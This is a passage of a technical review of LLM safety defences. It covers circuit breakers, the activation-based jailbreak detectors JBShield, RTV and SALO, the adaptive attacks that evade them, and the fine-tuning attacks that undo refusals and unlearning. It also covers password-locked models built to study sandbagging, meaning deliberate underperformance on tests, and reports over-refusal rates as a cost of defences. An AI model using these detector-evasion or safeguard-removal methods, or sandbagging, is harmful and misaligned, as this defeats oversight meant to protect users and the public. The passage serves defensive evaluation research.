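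Their other, more effective attack searched for a prompt that would give the model internal activations like those of a version altered to comply with harmful requests. This broke the circuit-breaker model easily, even when the testers also required the prompt to read fluently. The search needs the model's weights but produces ordinary text, so someone could run the search on a downloaded copy and then send the prompt to a company that hosts the same model.

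The testers also found that circuit breakers caused far more unnecessary refusals than the original paper suggested. The refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to sound suspicious. Zou and colleagues had reported a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on requests from real users.

These numbers are compatible. When the testers tried 200 requests from real users, the model refused 5.5% without circuit breakers and 9% with them, which is close to the original result. But most refusals of those requests had little to do with danger. Claude 3 Opus refused about 20% of them, compared with 9% of the OR-Bench prompts, in some cases because they asked for stories about copyrighted characters. OR-Bench concentrates on borderline cases, where a safety defence is most likely to change the model's behaviour, so it is the better test of whether the defence makes the model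 refuse more harmless requests.

One tester also found that adding a phrase such as "without breaking the law" to a harmless request could make the circuit-breaker model refuse. For example, it refused a made-up request from someone with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted help getting treatment. The model also rejected harmful requests phrased as euphemisms or translated into French, so it was doing more than matching suspicious words. But a model that refuses more requests of every kind will also refuse more attacks, so some of its extra robustness may come from being more cautious. The testers nevertheless thought circuit breakers generalised better than most defences they had seen.

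### How an adaptive attack defeated JBShield

Detectors give the attacker a second problem, because a prompt has to obtain a harmful answer and also receive a low score. JBShield is a detector that gives each prompt two scores, both calculated from the activation at its last token:

score = cos(h − m, v)

Here h is the prompt's activation, m is the average activation of a group of reference prompts, and v is a direction learned from examples. For the "toxic" score, the reference prompts are harmless and v separates harmful prompts from them. For the "jailbreak" score, the reference prompts are plainly harmful and v separates jailbreaks from those prompts. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds. The question about opening a neighbour's door should get a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, so JBShield would leave it to the model's refusal training.

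The JBShield paper reports a 0% success rate for an attack that took the detector into account, a version of GCG modified to weaken the toxic signal. However, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), the paper did not describe the attack's objective in detail, and no code was publicly available. Derya and Sunar therefore designed their own attacks and tested them on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests.

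An attack that only suppressed the model's refusals succeeded on six requests, because JBShield caught nearly all the rest. One that only lowered the toxic score succeeded on 47. The final attack did both and also succeeded on 47. Its reported success rate is 53.4% because the rate counts only the 88 requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt. The attack that only lowered the toxic score produced 94 candidates, so its 47 successes come to 50%. Combining the two aims therefore seems to have added little in this comparison.

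JBShield's weakness was its rule that both scores have to be high, which meant an attacker needed to lower only one. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every prompt that the final attack produced, but this made no difference. Changing the number of calibration examples did not fix the problem, and the attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. A second version of JBShield, which edits the model's activations when it detects a problem, reduced the main success rate from 53.4% to 30.7%.

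### The rebuilt detector

Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 readings per prompt. It then calculates how unusual this combination of readings is:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

In this formula, f is the list of readings for the new prompt, μ is the average list for a reference group, and Σ describes how much each reading varies and which ones vary together. RTV calculates the new prompt's distance from a group of harmless prompts and from a group of plainly harmful ones, and uses the smaller distance. It flags prompts that are far from both groups.

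This distance can be large even when each reading looks normal individually. Suppose there were only two readings, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they usually rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt with readings of 1 and 1 would have a distance of about 1.0, while one with readings of 1 and −1 would have a distance of about 4.5.

RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attacks on JBShield, using a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate prompts. Derya and Sunar then gave an attacker full knowledge of RTV and up to 600 search steps per request. The better of two new attacks succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took about 515 steps on average, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

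They explain this as a conflict between the attacker's two aims. Suppressing refusal moves the activations away from the pattern that harmless prompts produce, so the attacker struggles to get an answer and look harmless at once. However, the printed formula for the attack raises a doubt, because the term meant to move a prompt towards the harmless group gets smaller as the prompt moves away from it. Minimising the formula would therefore make detection more likely.

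This may only be a misprint, since the paper describes the term as having the opposite effect. But Derya and Sunar tried five weights for the term on 20 requests, and the smallest gave the highest success rate. The same mistake in the code would explain this result, though a real conflict between the two aims could also produce it. Until someone checks the code or repeats the attack, the 7% is weak evidence that RTV resists an informed attacker.

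RTV has other limits. It caught 58% of prompts from the rewriting attack PAIR, while JBShield's accuracy on them was 77%. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on only one model and did not try embedding attacks. They cite earlier work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers with access to the embeddings evaded detectors that applied the same distance measure to raw activations.

### SALO and a different 7%

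*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SALO, a detector that examines every token across a range of middle layers and keeps the strongest signals it finds. It does this because the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If an attacker adds a string after a harmful request, the string can change the reply but not the activations for the request.

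This is a good argument against attacks that add text at the end of a request. It does not apply to an attacker who rewrites the request, adds text before it or changes its embeddings. SALO also depends on the model detecting the harm, so it can miss encoded requests that the model cannot decode.

SALO caught at least 85% of prompts from each of three kinds of jailbreak on three models, with a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless but suspicious-sounding questions. Hu and colleagues then ran an attack designed to lower SALO's score on 70 requests to Qwen2.5-7B. Detection fell from 98.6% to 84.3%, and the model gave harmful answers to 7% of requests.

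That 7% includes harmful answers that SALO flagged, so it is not comparable with RTV's. Only one request in 70 produced a harmful answer that SALO did not flag. That request was for a review of a product the writer had never used, which is dishonest but not very dangerous.

The attack was also weak. It ran for 50 steps, compared with up to 600 in the RTV test, and put heavy weight on evading the detector. It obtained harmful answers on fewer requests than ordinary GCG, which succeeded on 25.7%. Some of its prompts became so garbled that they no longer conveyed the original request to the model. A short search with one setting can't establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the signal without destroying the harmful meaning.

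### How far to trust designers' own tests

| Defence | Who designed the attack | Requests on which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, embedding attack | The defence's designers | 9.6% |
| Circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, embedding attack | Outside researchers | 100%, with 20 answers each |
| JBShield | The defence's designers | 0% |
| JBShield | Outside researchers | 47% |
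| RTV | The defence's designers | 7% |
| SALO | The defence's designers | 1.4% |

Designers have less reason to keep improving an attack on their own defence once it fails, while outside researchers tend to continue until it succeeds, so the two groups can get very different results without any dishonesty. Derya and Sunar had at least shown that they could break someone else's detector before they tested their own. Even so, the low numbers for RTV and SALO are best read as the results of particular attacks, since they don't measure how well a more determined attacker would do.

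*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, November 2026), an independent comparison, tested four detectors that use activations or gradients on four models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. Even without adaptive attacks, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families when set to flag about 1% of real users' harmless prompts.

The same detectors looked much better on AUROC, the measure that papers on detectors usually report. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. One detector, MTK, averaged 0.962 on Llama-3 but caught only 17.4% of attacks at the 1% setting. This can happen when a small number of harmless prompts score higher than most attacks and so raise the threshold.

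A detector's false alarm rate also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from a set of curated instructions, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users. They did not include RTV or SALO in this comparison, but Derya and Sunar also set RTV's threshold on curated prompts, so RTV might raise more false alarms in practice.

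Random choices can also make a published result look better than is typical. MTK compares each prompt with a randomly selected set of examples. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated its evaluation with about 50 random selections for each model. The selection in the released code gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. The team does not speculate about the reason, but recommends reporting results for several selections.

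### Detectors in commercial products

Anyone who runs the model themselves can leave a detector off, however accurate it is. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a probe that the AI company Reflection AI built to detect misuse of its Beam model for hacking. The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters and reads activations from one layer. It runs in the software that serves the model, on a separate processor if the operator wants, and Beam produces the same activations whether or not the probe is reading them.

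Detectors are more useful when a company controls the computers that run the model. Customers of a closed service can't switch the probe off, and they normally can't see its score or compute gradients through it. Besides the probes in Gemini and Claude, Alfano and colleagues cite recent work on similar probes by OpenAI and the interpretability company Goodfire.

Tests of these systems still differ in how much the attacker can learn. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had already worked on Beam, and estimated that the probe would reduce the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. With the probe, at least one recorded attack still succeeded for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, compared with 77 without it. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so these results are little evidence of how well it would stop someone who keeps trying to get past it.

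In an early study of probes, Anthropic acknowledged the same gap and called for further testing with adaptive attacks. People who could change their approach as they went later spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The one high-risk vulnerability mentioned earlier took 30 hours to discover, and no jailbreak worked on all eight target questions. This is better evidence than a replay, but the testers could send only prompts. The main testing programme for an earlier version, without probes, also found no such jailbreak, but experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

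If a company hosts a model that is also available to download, customers cannot remove the company's detector, but an attacker can download the same model, train a similar detector and search for prompts that evade it. Some of those prompts might then work on the hosted service.

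## Do they survive further fine-tuning?

In most tests, these defences do not survive further fine-tuning. An attacker who fine-tunes a model protected by representation rerouting or latent adversarial training usually recovers most of what the defence suppressed. In one test, a rerouted model scored 0.26 on hazardous biology questions, close to guessing, and 0.66 after tampering. The original model scored 0.70. In August 2026 another team reported a rerouted model that largely resisted fine-tuning, but gave few details of the attack.

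### Ten examples against GPT-3.5

Researchers knew that ordinary refusal training was fragile before anyone proposed circuit breakers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which let customers choose only the number of passes over the examples.

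Fine-tuning searches for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the answers in the examples more likely:

minimise over Δθ: Σ −log p(answer | request; θ + Δθ)

The fine-tuning loss covers only the new examples. If none of them contains a refusal, the loss doesn't penalise changes that make refusals rarer.

The most direct attack fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. It cost less than $0.20 and made the model comply with nearly any harmful request, including kinds not among the ten. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make such models safe.

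A company can screen uploaded examples for harmful content, so Qi and colleagues also wrote ten with no openly harmful content. These taught the models to put obedience to the user first. After training on them, both models complied with almost any harmful request.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of harmless instructions and answers. This also weakened refusals, though less than the attacks did. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training may overwrite a model's safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training to refuse. Someone who adapts a model to tutor schoolchildren could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

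### Recovering hazardous biology knowledge

Defences that act on internal representations change more of the model's computation than refusal training does, so they might be harder to undo. Che and colleagues tested this with eight unlearning methods, including representation rerouting and RMU. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method to forget biology papers, and saved eight versions of the model during each run. They also included one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65.

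They ran eleven attacks on each model. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model:

- Two altered the input embeddings or the activations at an internal layer.
- One deleted the 15% of weights that mattered least to the model's output.
- Three fine-tuned the model, one of them on unrelated encyclopedia text.

Each attack had to apply the same change to every question, so it was less likely to succeed simply by pushing the model towards a particular answer.

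To compare the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio − 0.25)

Rerouting lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 0.70 to 0.26, a fall of 0.44. The largest useful fall was 0.45, because random guessing would score 0.25. General ability, a weighted average of three tests, fell by about 0.01. The unlearning score was therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96, the highest of the eight methods.

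| Model | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

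Prompts raised the rerouted model's score by only 0.02, while tampering raised it by 0.40, about 91% of what the unlearning had removed. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have ranked rerouting first, but RMU kept more of the knowledge suppressed after tampering. The three methods not shown in the table ended between 0.64 and 0.71.

Adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not help here. The combined model had a higher WMDP-Bio score than plain RMU at both the start and the end. In the relearning test by Sheshadri and colleagues, described earlier, adding it had helped. Che and colleagues chose their own training settings for each method, which may explain part of the difference. Together, the two results are weak evidence that latent adversarial training makes unlearning last longer.

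Only TAR kept the score low, but its conversation score was 0.12 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Che and colleagues found that it often struggled to produce fluent text, so its resistance to fine-tuning is not very useful.

The attacks were also small. Che and colleagues say they used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, although their appendix lists some attacks with 400 examples and up to 50 steps. The smallest attack used a single step on 64 examples and raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Those examples came from a set of biology papers chosen to exclude hazardous material, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

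### Making defended models comply again

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers mainly to stop a model from producing harmful answers, rather than to make it unlearn biology. Che and colleagues therefore repeated their attacks on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including the rerouted model from Zou and colleagues and the latent-adversarial model from Sheshadri and colleagues. Che's team fine-tuned the models for at most 16 steps on 16 to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers, and graded the responses with StrongREJECT.

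All eight safety-trained models became more compliant under attack, and fine-tuning was among the most effective methods. On each of them, including the rerouted and latent-adversarial models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks beat the best of five prompt attacks. This did not hold for the ninth model, which its maker had already trained to comply with any request, presumably leaving little resistance for fine-tuning to remove.

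Fine-tuning did not generally outperform Cascade, a commercial attack from Haize Labs that works through a conversation of several messages. The comparison somewhat favours Cascade, because the researchers sent each fine-tuned model only one request. Still, an attacker with good tools may not need access to the weights to get a harmful answer from one of these models.

### Fine-tuning as a warning about unknown jailbreaks

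Developers of closed models can use fine-tuning tests too, because someone may invent a better prompt after release. Che and colleagues compare their approach to testing a building under heavier loads than it should ever have to carry.

The five prompt attacks served as stand-ins for attacks that nobody had yet invented, since none of the defences had trained on them. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of these attacks on 64 of the 65 unlearned models. If a model's score stays low after fine-tuning, an evaluator therefore has some reason to expect that new prompts will not raise it much either.

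Suppose two evaluators test the rerouted model. One tries only prompts and reports 0.28, while the other also tampers with the model and reports 0.66. If the developer keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, 0.66 may overstate what customers could extract. But the prompt-only result doesn't show that the knowledge is still in the model, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to release the model.

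The UK AI Security Institute provided a stricter test with its own attack, which most of the research team could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also took less computation than GCG, an automated search for prompts. The team's version of GCG ran the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times, while each fine-tuning attack took a handful of training steps.

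Models that lost more of their protection under milder tampering, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text, also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used results from some attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would do. Adding tampering results raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

These patterns come from versions of a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the predictions carried over poorly to a different test of biology knowledge from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, but not an upper limit, because it isn't guaranteed to elicit more than a prompt can. The Cascade results are already a partial exception to that pattern.

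### Forty attempts per attack

A fine-tuning attack can fail because of poor settings, just as a search for embeddings can. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark that reduces this problem by trying many settings. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, software made 40 attempts, using the results of earlier attempts to choose settings for later ones. The training sets had 1,350 examples and some runs lasted 1,024 steps, far more than Che and colleagues used.

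Hossain and colleagues then selected the attempt with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. When they maximised harmfulness without this limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

Two of the nine attacks trained the model on benign text from books. Six used harmful examples, including one set in French. Three of these six were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which teaches the model to respond to a jailbreak or trigger phrase by adding it to each harmful example. The last was an embedding attack, which leaves the weights unchanged. Hossain and colleagues ran it with fixed settings because a full search would have taken too much compute.

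One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it adjusted every weight and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method. For every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74 without exceeding the limit on lost ability.

### Five published defences

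The 21 models included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Four used methods described earlier: representation rerouting, latent adversarial training, the contrastive training of Simko and colleagues, and TAR. The fifth used ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse even while its refusal direction is removed. Hossain and colleagues tested the weights that the defences' designers had published, so a poor result can't come from a faulty reimplementation.

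| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average refusal rate after malicious attacks | Highest StrongREJECT score under any attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 10% | 0.88 |
| Representation rerouting | About 9–13% | Above 0.74 |
| Latent adversarial training | About 9–13% | Above 0.74 |
| ReFAT | About 9–13% | Above 0.74 |
| Contrastive training | About 9–13% | 0.87 |
| TAR | 38% | 0.76 |

After malicious attacks, the models defended with rerouting, latent adversarial training or ReFAT refused about as often as the undefended model. A rerouted model is meant to break down instead of refusing, so its refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the defence failed. But the rerouted model's average StrongREJECT score under its worst attack was above 0.74, so most of its answers to harmful requests must have been readable and detailed.

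Contrastive training helped only when the fine-tuning was benign. After the two benign attacks, the defended model's average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both models averaged 0.85. Each score comes from the most harmful of 40 attempts, so a customer with no bad intentions, who would choose settings for their own task, might do less damage to either model.

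The choice of judge also matters. When Hossain and colleagues graded the same answers with a smaller model trained to imitate StrongREJECT's scores, the malicious average was 0.70 for contrastive training and 0.76 for the undefended model, a small advantage at best. The abstract of an earlier version of their study, *TamperBench*, called contrastive training (under the name Triplet) "a leading alignment-stage defense", but the later version reports only partial improvements. Simko is an author of both the defence and the benchmark, so the negative result does not come from a rival group.

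TAR resisted malicious attacks better than the others, but the published model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the problem was formatting, since 22% of its responses lacked the required answer letter. A grader that accepted other formats raised the score only to 0.24, so the model had also lost real ability. Hossain and colleagues also trained their own defended models with seven methods, and none withstood the full set of attacks while staying useful.

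The larger model was no harder to attack. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Neither model had an added defence, so rerouting or a similar method might still withstand more fine-tuning on a larger model. Today's strongest open-weight models are different enough from Llama-3-8B that somebody should test this directly.

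### Measuring protection during the attack

A test at the end of fine-tuning can miss a useful difference. A model that stays safe for 400 steps takes more effort to attack than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore tested eleven models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. They gave each model a score at each point:

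score = (1 − WMDP-Bio accuracy) × general accuracy

General accuracy is the average accuracy on three tests. A model that correctly answers 60% of the hazardous biology questions and has a general accuracy of 70% scores 0.40 × 0.70, or 0.28. The overall result is the area under the curve of this score over the run, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Latent adversarial training scored 0.321, rerouting 0.297 and TAR 0.145, while an undefended model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that latent adversarial training gives the best balance of the three defences, but it beat the undefended model by only 0.005. Changing the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than the gap between it and either rerouting or latent adversarial training. The undefended model was also a newer release than the Llama 3 model underlying the defences,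 and each test had only 100 questions.

A bigger problem is that the score measures biology knowledge. Zou and colleagues trained the rerouted model in this comparison to stop harmful replies, not to forget biology. Models rarely refuse WMDP-Bio questions, so this one probably had most of the knowledge from the start. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini model, which had no added defence, got the best score, 0.358. A model can score well by knowing little hazardous biology to begin with, so the results are not much evidence about whether rerouting keeps a model from complying.

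### A rerouted model that resisted

The main opposing evidence comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) created artificial examples by training models to answer science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password has to find another way to reveal the hidden ability.

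Le and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap that an attack closed:

recovery = (accuracy after attack − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with password − locked accuracy)

If a model gets 5% of questions right without the password and 85% with it, an attack that raises accuracy from 5% to 45% recovers 50% of the gap. On eleven models with only a password lock, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on average. Recovery can exceed 100% because a fine-tuned model sometimes scores higher than the locked model does with the password.

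The researchers then added representation rerouting to a locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, targeting the activations that occur when the password is missing. Fine-tuning then recovered at most 19% of the gap, compared with 102% for the same type of model without rerouting. In the example above, recovering 19% would raise accuracy from 5% to only about 20%.

Le and colleagues' own method, reference-grafting, did even worse. It sets a model's activations along a chosen direction to the value they have when the model answers honestly. It recovered 99% of the gap on the plain lock but −11% after rerouting, meaning accuracy fell below its locked level. Le and colleagues explain that rerouting acts every time the model runs, so later layers undo a fixed edit made at an earlier layer.

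The rerouted model still had the hidden ability, and with the password it did almost as well as the original. Le and colleagues had installed the rerouting as a LoRA adapter, and removing the adapter restored the ordinary password lock, which fine-tuning can undo. An attacker who received the adapter as a separate file could therefore delete it and then fine-tune the lock away. A developer could prevent this by merging the adapter into the weights before release.

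Hofstätter and colleagues introduced this combination of password lock and circuit breaker in their 2025 paper, *The Elicitation Game*, and were more positive about fine-tuning. According to Le and colleagues, the paper found that fine-tuning could reveal hidden abilities when editing activations failed. On code-writing tasks, fine-tuning was the only method that worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended it for evaluations.

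The conflict may have several causes, the most important probably being how much effort went into each attack. Le and colleagues used fine-tuning mainly as a comparison for their own method, and they do not report how many examples or steps they used against the rerouted model. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack. Until someone runs a similar search on the rerouted password model, the 19% is the result of only one attack of unknown strength.

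The tasks differed too. The password model had to hide its answers to a narrow set of multiple-choice questions, so the rerouting could concentrate on them, whereas a circuit breaker for a public chatbot has to cover many kinds of harmful request. Zou and colleagues found that protection varied outside the categories they had trained on. Model size may also matter, since Qwen2.5-1.5B is much smaller than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in most of the other experiments.

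Results can also depend on how researchers measure success. Le and colleagues applied grafting to a rerouted model published by Hofstätter and colleagues. It appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, but 35% when they let the model write freely and required coherent text. Rerouting had left the model able to pick the right letter but not to write a sensible answer.

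This casts some doubt on the biology result from Che and colleagues, because WMDP-Bio is also a multiple-choice test. A rerouted model that scores 0.66 after tampering might still produce garbled text when asked to explain a procedure. The StrongREJECT results from Hossain and colleagues are not open to the same doubt, because their judge read full answers from the fine-tuned models and rated how specific and convincing they were.

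## Why does fine-tuning undo them so quickly?

Fine-tuning undoes these defences quickly mainly because most of them leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights. In one experiment, fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material brought an unlearned model almost back to its original score. The attacker's training also contains nothing that keeps the defence in place. The number of steps an attack takes depends heavily on the learning rate and the shape of the loss. Researchers have used this to slow attackers down, but an informed attacker can reverse the effect. Removing the knowledge should help, but work from October 2026 proves that removal alone doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

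### Ten unrelated examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned three versions of Zephyr-7B. They used text that did not cover the test questions, so that the attack would not simply teach the models the answers. One version was the published RMU model. They trained the other two themselves, one with an unlearning method called NPO and the other with a preference-training method called DPO, which taught the model to refuse hazardous questions.

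| WMDP-Bio score | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After removing directions from activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After deleting a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

The unprotected model scored 64.4%, so fine-tuning on ten examples closed about 92% of the gap for RMU. This lowered MMLU scores by less than two percentage points. With 1,000 unrelated examples, all three models recovered completely. RMU, the only one of the three methods that works directly on activations, was the easiest to undo.

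The last two rows of the table involve no training. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights can't add knowledge of virology, so the knowledge behind the higher score must have been there already. The attack on directions is a little less realistic, because its main version compares the unlearned model with the original, and an attacker who has the original could just use that. Łucki and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need the original model.

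They also tried to read answers from the RMU model's activations, layer by layer, and got at most 31.8% right. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that probes could recover almost nothing after unlearning. RMU seems to stop the model from computing the answers while leaving most of what it needs to compute them in the weights. Failing to recover answers with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

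### Facts the attacker never supplied

Even unrelated fine-tuning text might contain a hint about what a model has unlearned. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether fine-tuning could bring back facts that nobody could work out from the training examples. For example, learning the dates of hundreds of other events doesn't tell anyone whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If a model unlearns all these dates, relearns most of them and then gets the rest right too, the rest must have survived in its weights.

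Their definition of removal is strict. Information about an answer is gone only if the weights after unlearning would look the same, apart from random variation, whatever the answer had been:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger made Llama-3-8B unlearn sets of 785 facts. They then fine-tuned it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. They gave the original model the same fine-tuning and compared the two:

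recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. Guessing inflates this rate slightly because it earns 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 31%, which is far below 88%. On historical dates, much of the knowledge came back even after RMU training so strong that the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep had fallen to 25%.

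The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%, which is not much better than guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, but RMU's rate stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. Tests that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

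A low recovery rate doesn't prove that facts were removed, because a model could hide each one in a different place, and relearning some would then not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger built a model designed to hide birthdays person by person. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test can recover hidden facts in at least one case of this kind. Retraining also recovered as much from a model defended with RepNoise, a method meant to resist fine-tuning, as from the original.

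Neither team tested representation rerouting, but Che and colleagues saw quick recovery in most of the eight methods they studied, which included it.

### Nobody trains for the defence after release

An attacker's fine-tuning leaves out the rerouting loss, which rises if harmful activations turn back towards their original direction. In the earlier two-number example, rerouting turned an activation from (3, 4) to (4, −3). If moving it back makes the attacker's chosen answers more likely, gradient descent will move it back. The upper layers probably make this easier. On Llama-3-8B, the rerouting adapters stopped at layer 20, so the eleven layers above kept their original weights and can presumably still turn the original activations into readable instructions.

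Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also undo a defence, even though they give the optimiser no obvious reason to restore harmful answers. Gradient conflict, where some harmless examples happen to push the weights directly against the safety training, is a common explanation but can't be the main cause. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models trained to refuse and fine-tuned them on examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, on examples that conflicted little, and on a random selection. All three weakened refusals to a similar degree, and 100 harmless examples were enough to raise the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%.

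The effects of safety training also persisted in these models. Guo and colleagues read the activations layer by layer and found that the refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without any training, and a few safety examples restored refusals. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly reports that safety mechanisms largely survive fine-tuning but lose influence over the output. A developer could therefore preserve refusals by mixing safety examples into later training, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

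Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, explain which parts of a defence harmless text can reach. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the gradient for one weight is:

gradient of W_ij = (error signal at output i) × x_j

If x_j, the input that the weight multiplies, is zero throughout the training text, the weight doesn't change. Fine-tuning on harmless text can therefore undo a change to a weight only if that weight's input is nonzero somewhere in the text.

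This suggests that a defence would last longer if it changed only weights that matter mostly for hazardous text. Chen and colleagues tried this by deleting such weights from Qwen2.5-14B, which lowered its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%. Harmless fine-tuning then left the score at 41.7%. After RMU, the same kind of fine-tuning raised it from 47.9% to 55.2%. But deleting the weights also reduced the model's general knowledge, cutting its MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

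Across 30 unlearned models, the amount of forgotten material an attack recovered was more strongly correlated with a score for how well unlearning had targeted the right weights (−0.78) than with how far it had moved the weights from their original values (−0.36). A perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1, since better targeting or a larger move should mean less recovery. The argument about gradients is weaker against an attacker who has hazardous text, because that text activates the weights that harmless text leaves alone.

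### How harmless training drifts into refusals

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that even harmless training can shift a model's weights in safety-related directions, because training doesn't follow a straight line. The gradient changes as the weights move, and this can bend the path towards those directions. Their argument contradicts some researchers' expectation that harmless training would miss these directions almost entirely, as a random update would. If refusals depended on 20 directions in the weight space of an 8-billion-parameter model, a random update would, on average, put only 20 parts in 8 billion of its squared length along them.

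They prove that, early in training, the damage to safety grows at least in proportion to:

λγ²t⁴

Here t is training time, λ is how sharply safety worsens along the sensitive directions, and γ is how strongly the training path bends towards them. Doubling the training time multiplies this quantity by 16, so a model's safety could seem unaffected at first and then deteriorate quickly.

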